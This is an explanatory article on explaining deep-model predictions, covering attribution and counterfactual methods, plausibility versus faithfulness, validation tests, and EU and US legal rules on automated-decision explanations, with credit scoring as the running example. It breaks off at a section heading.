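# Explaining the predictions of deep models: from plausible explanation to validated understanding

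## What an explanation of a prediction is, and what would validate it

An explanation of a prediction says why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public bodies want such explanations because they rely on models whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow, and because the law sometimes requires them to give reasons. Over the past decade or so, researchers in explainable AI have published dozens of methods that can produce an explanation for almost any model. Most of these methods give local explanations, which cover one output for one input, and most are post-hoc, meaning that they run as a separate procedure after training. A method can produce an explanation every time it is run even if the explanation is wrong about the model.

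Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year. The applicant may want to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what would have to change for the next application to succeed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these three aims for explanations addressed to the person affected. The lender's developer worries that the refusal came from a fault in the data or the training that will recur across thousands of applications. A regulator cares less about this applicant than about how the model behaves in general and what it would do in conditions absent from its training data. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, sorted such questions using a default-risk model they had fitted to data on 6 million UK mortgages. They judged the question about unfamiliar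 conditions the hardest to answer fully. A straight-line model can be extended to interest rates outside the data, but the only way to learn what their machine-learning model predicts there is to run it.

An answer that satisfies one of these people may be useless to another. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduced an IBM toolkit, the loan officer checks a recommendation by looking at similar applicants whom the bank also approved, while the refused applicant gets an explanation based on his own profile. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that current explanation tools for credit scoring serve developers and produce output that is alien to people with no experience of machine learning.

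The difficulty starts with how a deep model stores what it has learned. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers, and each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, sums them and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, but it does not require any single weight or unit to represent something a loan officer would recognise. Information about income may be spread across hundreds of units, and one unit may respond to income, age and postcode together, so the bank could print out every weight and still not understand a prediction. Wachter and colleagues trained a toy network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had, by their count, 941 weights. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations* (2025) lists deep learning and large language models among the systems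 that are often difficult to explain.

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly, such as a short points table or a shallow decision tree. Size matters as well as type. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a very deep tree or a linear model with a great many inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

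### The main kinds of explanation

The gradient of a model's output gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the output would change if that feature moved very slightly. It takes little computation, since training a network uses the same kind of calculation. Because it gives each feature a number for its contribution, it is a feature attribution, and when drawn as a heatmap over the pixels of an image it is called a saliency map. Each number describes only a tiny change at one point, and Lipton noted that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real one. The analyst chooses the reference, and a different choice can give different numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys several families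 of attribution methods and concludes that all of them build in some choice of this kind.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without looking inside the model at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take the input $x$ and make many copies with random parts switched off: words missing from a text, patches of an image greyed out. They run the model $f$ on each copy $z$ and fit to the results a linear model $g$ with a limited number of non-zero weights, choosing the $g$ that minimises

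$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z'$ records which parts the copy retains, $D$ is a distance between inputs, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance from $x$. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. The parts the analyst started with limit what these weights can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a later study of LIME, showed that the fitting is also uncertain.

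SHAP shares out a prediction among the features by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team has earned among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, begin with the model's average output and bring in the applicant's features one at a time. How far the output moves when income enters can depend on which features are already in, so SHAP averages the movement over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

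$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others are unknown. The values for all features, added to the average output, give the actual output exactly. There is more than one way to average over the unknown features. They can vary as they do among people who share the known values, or they can vary as though the known values had no bearing on them, and Sarpong and Commey state that the two calculations agree only when the features are independent. Ignoring the dependence makes the estimate much simpler, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, report that this is mainly what people use in practice.

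Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give nothing to absent features, and never lower a feature's number when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once $v$, the function that assigns a value to each subset of features, is fixed, but it doesn't establish whether that division describes how the model works.

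A counterfactual explanation names a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. In the example from Wachter and colleagues, the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. To find such a point, a program holds the model fixed and searches for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures how far $x'$ lies from the real application, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the program raises until the output is close enough to $y'$. Their preferred $d$ divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results, which favours changing few features. Günther and colleagues add a caution. Only the nearest input that flips the decision would guarantee that every smaller change leaves it alone, and practical programs settle for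 an input that is merely near.

A prediction may also depend on features that its counterfactual leaves unchanged. When Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring each law student's predicted grade to the average, the counterfactuals changed black students' race to white but left white students' race unchanged, even though both sets came from the same network. The changes for black students are evidence that the network's output depends on race, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the output doesn't depend on it.

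Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for a circuit, a subset of its components that they claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as comparing debts with income. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, many of them first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's internal activity with only a few features active at a time. They then name each feature after inspecting the inputs that activate it. The name is a hypothesis, which they usually test with an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value (or, in other settings, an input) to see how the output changes.

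Language models can also explain their answers in words, either on request after answering or through a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In 2016, Lipton discussed an earlier example, a system in which one model played a game and another learned to describe its strategy by imitating human players' explanations. He observed that such descriptions may not be faithful to how the playing model makes decisions, however plausible they look. In a modern language model, a single network writes both the answer and the explanation, and the chain of thought becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer. But ordinary text generation does not check the explanation against the computation that produced it.

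### One explanation, two models

A correct attribution can leave out a lot about a model, as a small example shows. Let $a$ and $b$ be two yes-or-no items on a loan form, such as a steady job and a clean payment record. They are independent, and each equals 1 for half the applicants. Model A outputs 1 only if both are 1. Model B outputs $-0.5+0.75a+0.75b$.

| Steady job ($a$) | Clean record ($b$) | Model A | Model B |
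|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both models average 0.25 over all applicants, so $v(\varnothing)=0.25$ for each. For an applicant with both items, learning that $a=1$ raises Model A's expected output to 0.5, and then learning that $b=1$ raises it to 1. So $a$ adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes last, which averages to 0.375. Under Model B, learning that $a=1$ raises the expected output to $-0.5+0.75+0.375=0.625$, so $a$ adds 0.375 whether it comes first ($0.625-0.25$) or last ($1-0.625$). Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models, the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, also gives $0.75\times(1-0.5)=0.375$. By symmetry, $b$ gets 0.375 in both models too.

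The two explanations are identical, including the starting average, and both are calculated correctly. Yet if the applicant loses the clean record, Model A's output drops to 0 and Model B's only to 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.2, a bank using A would reject the applicant and a bank using B would lend. The outputs differ because Model A raises its output only when both items are present, while Model B adds a fixed amount for each. Averaging over the orders removes this difference from the explanations.

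Jung and Bracke found something similar with real mortgages. Their simple model and their machine-learning model had very similar key drivers overall, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate. But when they plotted each borrower's interest rate against its influence on predicted default, the points formed a straight line for the simple model and an up-and-down scatter for the machine-learning model. A ranking of drivers doesn't show such shapes. Günther and colleagues base their definition of an informative explanation on this kind of ambiguity. They ask how far the explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be, and derive limits from the answer.

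### Plausibility and faithfulness

The reader of an explanation cannot directly see what produced the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

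Four years earlier, Lipton had warned that people who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are misleading but plausible. He compared this with college admissions and hiring, where appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A team with no intent to mislead still selects for plausibility if it tries four methods and keeps the one whose heatmaps the doctors like, and the doctors' approval afterwards adds no information about the model.

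The habit is common in research too. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a systematic review in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility as a criterion, more than any other criterion. It also points to wrong predictions that come with convincing explanations, the cases that ought to worry a lender most.

Helping users make better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

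An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output. It depends on the model, is specific to the case and contains no falsehood, but the applicant learns nothing from it. A useful explanation must make a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

### What can be checked

An explanation is validated when its claims about the model have passed tests that could have refuted them. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reports that the BIS paper lists this lack of a ground truth as one of several limitations. Explanations therefore have to be tested indirectly, and the available tests differ a good deal in how many false explanations they would let through.

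The most permissive test of an explanation is to ask an expert whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this as a test of faithfulness because someone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The expert can instead judge whether the explanation agrees with their own reasoning. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the study behind Jung and Bracke's post, reports that the loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate were key drivers of predicted default, in line with the economics literature. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the model, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a procedure that copied its answers from the literature would have agreed with it just as well.

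An expert's rejection of an explanation can be as misleading as an expert's approval. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave weight to the word "Posting". An expert would reject this explanation as implausible, but the training data support it. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. "Posting" was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the model is meant to detect.

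A somewhat better test is whether the explanation changes when the model does. An analyst can replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the heatmap doesn't change, it cannot have depended on anything the model learned. This test detects explanations that depend only on the input or the data, such as one that always highlights the applicant's largest number, but it detects few other faults. A random number generator seeded with the model's weights would pass, and SHAP values came out the same for A and B even though they do respond to the model.

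A more demanding approach is to treat the explanation as a forecast of what happens when inputs change. In an erasure test, the analyst deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest, expecting the output to change, or those it ranks lowest, expecting it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to an assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Model A violates this assumption because the value it gives a clean record depends entirely on the job. Even so, deleting a single feature is enough to distinguish A from B. LIME allows a rough version of the test, because anyone can measure how badly $g$ fits the altered copies. If all four possible applicants count equally, the best linear fit to Model B is perfect, while the best linear fit to Model A misses every output by 0.25. A counterfactual is even easier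 to test, by resubmitting the application with an income of £45,000. The weakness of all these tests is that an altered input may resemble nothing in the data. A model's response to a half-greyed photograph, for example, may reveal little about how it handles whole ones.

Changing inputs cannot distinguish two models that agree on every input. For example, one program could compute Model A by multiplying $a$ and $b$, and another by adding them and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. Suppose an explanation claims that the bank's model keeps a running total of good points. Testing this claim requires changing a value inside the model. If the applicant has one good point and the analyst overwrites the total with 2, the refusal should change to an approval. The multiplying program has no total to overwrite. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published evaluations assume that models with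 the same predictions share the same reasoning process, and these two programs give a reason to doubt that assumption. Claims about circuits and named internal features need this kind of test, although overwriting a value can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself.

The hardest test to pass by luck is predicting the model's behaviour on cases that were not used to produce the explanation. If the explanation is itself a small model, the analyst counts how often its decisions match those of the original. If it is a picture or a text, people can use it to predict the model's output on these cases, a procedure that Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Their accuracy measures the explanation's simulatability.

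The strength of the evidence from a good score on new cases depends on which cases are chosen. With a cut-off of 0.2, Models A and B make the same decision about every applicant who has both items or neither, so a description of B would score perfectly as an explanation of A on a sample of such applicants. The sample has to include cases where rival explanations predict different decisions. Even then, an explanation can predict well by naming a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses, so results on new cases are stronger evidence when combined with interventions.

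Probably no explanation of a deep model will pass such tests on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because an explanation is an approximation, it will always depart from the model on some inputs, so a search for counterexamples will always succeed. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and regions of the input space. The refused applicant therefore needs evidence from applications like theirs. Bracke and colleagues found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, so a test on one group is weak evidence that explanations are faithful for another.

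### From explanation to model, and from model to world

The tests described so far check whether an explanation matches the model, which is separate from whether the model matches the world. Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. An explanation reporting that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been faithful and would have passed any of these tests, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to care. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that used the model for triage would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

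Credit scoring has the same problem in a milder form. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve the debt ratio that feeds a credit score by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. An explanation that names the debt ratio can be accurate, and a borrower who acts on it may well get a better score without becoming more able to repay. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

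An explanation can also misdescribe the model even though what it says about the world is true. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that missed payments raise the risk of default, which is true, when its model relied on the applicant's postcode. An applicant who then spent a year paying bills on time would be refused again. The bank needs to correct its explanation, whereas in the pneumonia case the explanation is accurate and the hospital would need a different model.

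## Where explanations are required, and how they are checked in practice

If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of missed payments, when its model relied on the applicant's postcode, the explanation is false. Whether the bank has broken the law depends on where it lends and how much of the decision it automated. It can also depend on the date, because the European Union postponed a large part of its AI legislation in July 2026. Several of the laws that apply to such a refusal, as written, require a true explanation, but they specify much less about who should check it.

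### The European right to an explanation

The main provisions on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, are Articles 22 and 15(1)(h). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

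That wording does not settle who owes the information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the agency's calculation is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, even though it is the company that understands it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, points out that the judgment left open how much the agency has to explain.

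A Vienna court referred that question to the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford the contract.

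The dispute was about an explanation that appeared to be false, and the Vienna court asked whether the GDPR lets the recipient find out if it is. The court reasoned that otherwise any company could supply incorrect information and the right of access would be useless. A court-appointed expert listed what CK would need to recalculate her own score: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before hers and the six months after. These would help her check whether the disclosed formula fits the agency's treatment of other people, which is close to testing an explanation on new cases.

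The Court instead held that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Merely sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

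This suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. CK could not test such an explanation by running the altered application herself, because the agency held the model. It might also omit a feature the model depends on, as with the law students' grades. The Court suggested that a judge could find this format transparent and intelligible, but an explanation can have both qualities and still be false.

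The words "actually applied" are more demanding. In effect, they make faithfulness a legal requirement, because an explanation that describes some other procedure fails however well it reads. The Court therefore required that if the real profile differed from the result sent to CK, Dun & Bradstreet explain the difference and describe how it had obtained the real profile.

The judgment gives CK no way to establish whether the agency has complied. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can determine that it truly describes the basis of the decision. The CJEU answered this question together with two others, setting out the duty to explain without mentioning verification. It did point to a right, under another part of Article 15, to check one's personal data for accuracy. CK could use that right to correct a wrong date of birth, but not to find out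 whether her date of birth had lowered her score. The keywords at the head of the judgment include verifying the accuracy of the information provided. Those at the head of the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advisory opinion that preceded it, also include the information's consistency with the rating. Neither phrase appears in the ruling's operative part.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally excluded access in such cases. The Court rejected a general exclusion. A company that relies on trade secrets, or on other people's data protection rights, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The formula and the comparison scores could therefore reach someone able to test the explanation. The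 Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court could also check the information for accuracy, but the judgment assigns it only the weighing. An authority can go further, since Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. The CJEU would not do the checking itself, because it interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

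### Dutch guidance and the Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. On request, they should also explain the specific decision, including the personal data that influenced it, the weight of each factor, and intermediate steps such as scores. For a deep model, the specific explanation calls for one of the local methods. The draft mentions showing the weight of factors and describing how the data would have to change for a different outcome, but it warns that organisations may need to supplement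 both.

The draft also follows an Amsterdam court in telling organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly" because they are unclear. This is sensible advice for a company that knows why its system refused someone but would prefer not to say. However, when a company runs LIME on a deep network, the explanation it gets is an estimate, and unless the company has tested it, firm wording will make it sound more certain than it is.

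Under the draft, explanations should also be evaluated regularly, with stakeholder feedback as one source. Applicants can report that an explanation confused them, but not that it named the wrong factor, because they do not know which factor the model used. Hogan Lovells also describe the explanation as a way for people to check that their data are accurate and lawfully processed, a right that the CJEU had separated from the right to an explanation.

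The same authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews, and closed some permanently when the poor reviews continued. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet made a final decision.

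The European Data Protection Board reports no finding that Uber described its system falsely, so the case is a poor warning about bad explanations, despite the size of the fine. An authority can often establish an omission by reading the company's notices and tracing who took the decision. It would need access to the model and a test to show that an explanation is unfaithful.

### The AI Act's right, and whether it applies yet

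Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for credit scoring, recruitment and education. A person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when a human takes the final decision, according to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. A lender would therefore still owe an explanation if a loan officer signed off the model's refusals. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

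It is harder to say whether anyone can use it in December 2026. The Act was due to become generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute the change to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties that follow. The amending law postpones these sections to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the general date did not move.

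Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the postponed sections, and the Omnibus does not amend it. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But a lender has two good arguments that it does not have to provide one yet. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk has been postponed. Second, the amended Article 111 exempts providers and users of high-risk systems already in service before the date on which Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly after that date. If the date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027, this exemption covers every credit model in use in December 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court may eventually prefer the first reading, but for now a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

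The postponement also delays documents that could have helped test explanations. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document each system's design, logic, parameters and performance, and to tell its users how to interpret the output. An inspector could compare a refusal letter with those documents, but in many countries it is unclear who the inspector would be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists only five member states that had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania), plus three whose notifications awaited a final national decision.

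At EU level, the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers than any data protection authority has used in the cases described so far. The Office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts. Companies that answer its requests with incorrect or misleading information face fines. These fines are closer to a penalty for a false explanation than anything in Article 86, but they do not apply to false information given to applicants. The Office's powers also cover only a limited set of systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in very large online platforms, so a bank's in-house credit model would normally fall outside them.

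### Rules for credit and medicine

Lenders and makers of medical software face more specific rules as well, and the United States has some of the oldest.

| Rule | What someone must explain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force on one reading, with uncertain reach |
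| EU Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | On request, the logic that produced an output about the consumer | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
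| US exemption for clinical decision support software | The basis of a recommendation, so that a clinician can review it independently | In force |

None of these provisions directly requires anyone to test the explanation against the model. The Consumer Credit Directive's protections apply whenever automated processing of personal data is part of the creditworthiness assessment, so a lender cannot avoid them by having a person sign off on the decision. Borrowers can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A reviewer who examines the model's behaviour might find that the explanation is false, but the directive does not require that examination.

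Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes closest to a rule about faithfulness. Its official commentary requires the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For traditional scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for payment record. If all applicants average 35 and 32, the applicant falls short by 15 on income and 17 on payment record, so a lender giving a single reason would name the payment record. A lender may instead compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If those people average 30 and 22, the shortfalls are 10 and 7, and the reason becomes income. Both reasons describe the scorecard correctly, but they rest on different comparisons,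 and the applicant isn't told which one the lender used.

With a scorecard, anyone who has the points table can repeat this calculation. A deep network has no points for income, so the lender has to estimate income's contribution with a method such as SHAP, and the accuracy of the letter depends on that method. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a footnote to a May 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The footnote does not specify a test or an acceptable error. The circular is also only a statement of policy, which the CFPB can withdraw without the rule-making needed to change Regulation B.

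In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if it provides an explanation such as a saliency map on a chest X-ray. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation would be particularly harmful in an exempt tool that works from records and laboratory values, because the clinician would be reviewing a basis the model had not used, and the Food and Drug Administration would not have reviewed the tool as a device.

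### Choosing a method to satisfy the law

A company that wants to comply still has to decide which explanation method to use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to connect these methods to the Act's requirements. They argue that researchers usually define an explanation narrowly, as a technical account of an algorithm, whereas in law it is a means of holding organisations to account and keeping people in control. The team's legal expert sorted the Act's duties by who receives the explanation, what it covers and when it is due. The team then translated each duty into properties an explanation should have: faithfulness, robustness to irrelevant changes, and a suitable level of complexity.

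On the technical side, they went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms and concentrated on the algorithms cited by at least ten of the surveys. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven narrower properties. SHAP, when calculated exactly, received 5 for naming only features that influence the output and 5 for naming all of them. LIME received 2 on both, and 1 for stability, because its random alterations of the input can produce a different explanation on each run. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, received 5 for naming only features that influence the output but 1 for stability. A formula combines the ratings into a score for each method under each article of the Act.

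The ratings are expert judgements based on published studies. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, all of which Sovrano and colleagues say they changed. They also caution that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set and that a high compliance score does not prove compliance. In the earlier loan example, exact SHAP values were identical for Models A and B, even though the two models can treat the same applicant differently. A bank therefore cannot infer from a top mark for SHAP whether its explanation of one refusal would survive a test on the model. The scores may still be useful for ruling methods out. For example, a bank would struggle to defend an explanation in court if running LIME again gave a different one.

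### How people check explanations in practice

The law mostly leaves testing to whoever supplies the explanation. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. Eight (23.5 per cent) either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

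Respondents could give several answers about how they evaluated explanations. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Thirteen ran sanity checks, 12 used quantitative metrics and four ran user studies. Their reasons for choosing a method were mostly practical. Eighteen mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 that it was popular, while ten mentioned the rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution was the most common approach, but its 24 users employed 16 techniques. Nine respondents said it was unclear how to set a method's parameters. Such settings can change the explanation, as the reference input can in integrated gradients.

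With only 34 respondents, a count of eight would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 40 per cent even if the sample were random. It was not, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. A larger problem for anyone interested in legally required explanations is that only three of the 34 gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey provides very little evidence about the teams that write refusal letters. A lender with a compliance department might check its explanations more carefully than these respondents did, or it might check only that it sent a letter.

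Moshkovitz and colleagues also collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By the model's count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 11 per cent formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a user study. To check the model, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and their answers matched the model's on 22 of them (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little. The count also doesn't distinguish weak tests of faithfulness from strong ones, because it records what papers claim.

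The two surveys together suggest that tests of faithfulness are more common in publications than in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. That may be right, but the percentages would look the same if respondents simply did not know how to check an explanation. Different tests of faithfulness also measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another, so a practitioner first has to decide which test fits the claim.

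*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial comparison, based on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. It found that most explanations in use served engineers who were debugging a model, and that few reached the people whom the model affected. In the 2026 survey, 18 of the 34 respondents gave debugging as a goal, and 20 mentioned increasing trust. In answer to a separate question about difficulties, 15 said that they had struggled to explain results to end users. The studies used different methods and participants, so their results cannot be used to measure a trend. They do suggest that much of the field's practical experience comes from settings where a wrong explanation wastes an engineer's afternoon, and where the engineer can test the explanation by trying a fix. This experience may not carry over to people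 such as refused applicants, who can only reapply.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of inventing more methods. They consider the objection that deep learning produced working techniques first and theory later. They reply that deep learning researchers could see prediction accuracy improve, whereas explainability has no comparable signal of progress. User satisfaction is a poor substitute. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately, yet the survey's figures show that some of these 26 had not known how to check an explanation's quality. The paper also cites earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood and misused.

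## What mathematics shows an explanation can and cannot reveal

A lender could compute SHAP values exactly and still send an applicant an explanation from which she can learn nothing about how the model treats anyone else. Whether a correctly computed explanation rules anything out is a mathematical question that comes before any test of a particular explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) answer it for gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and a rule-based method called anchors in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They assume that each method runs perfectly, so their negative results also apply to the approximate versions used in practice.

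### What makes an explanation informative

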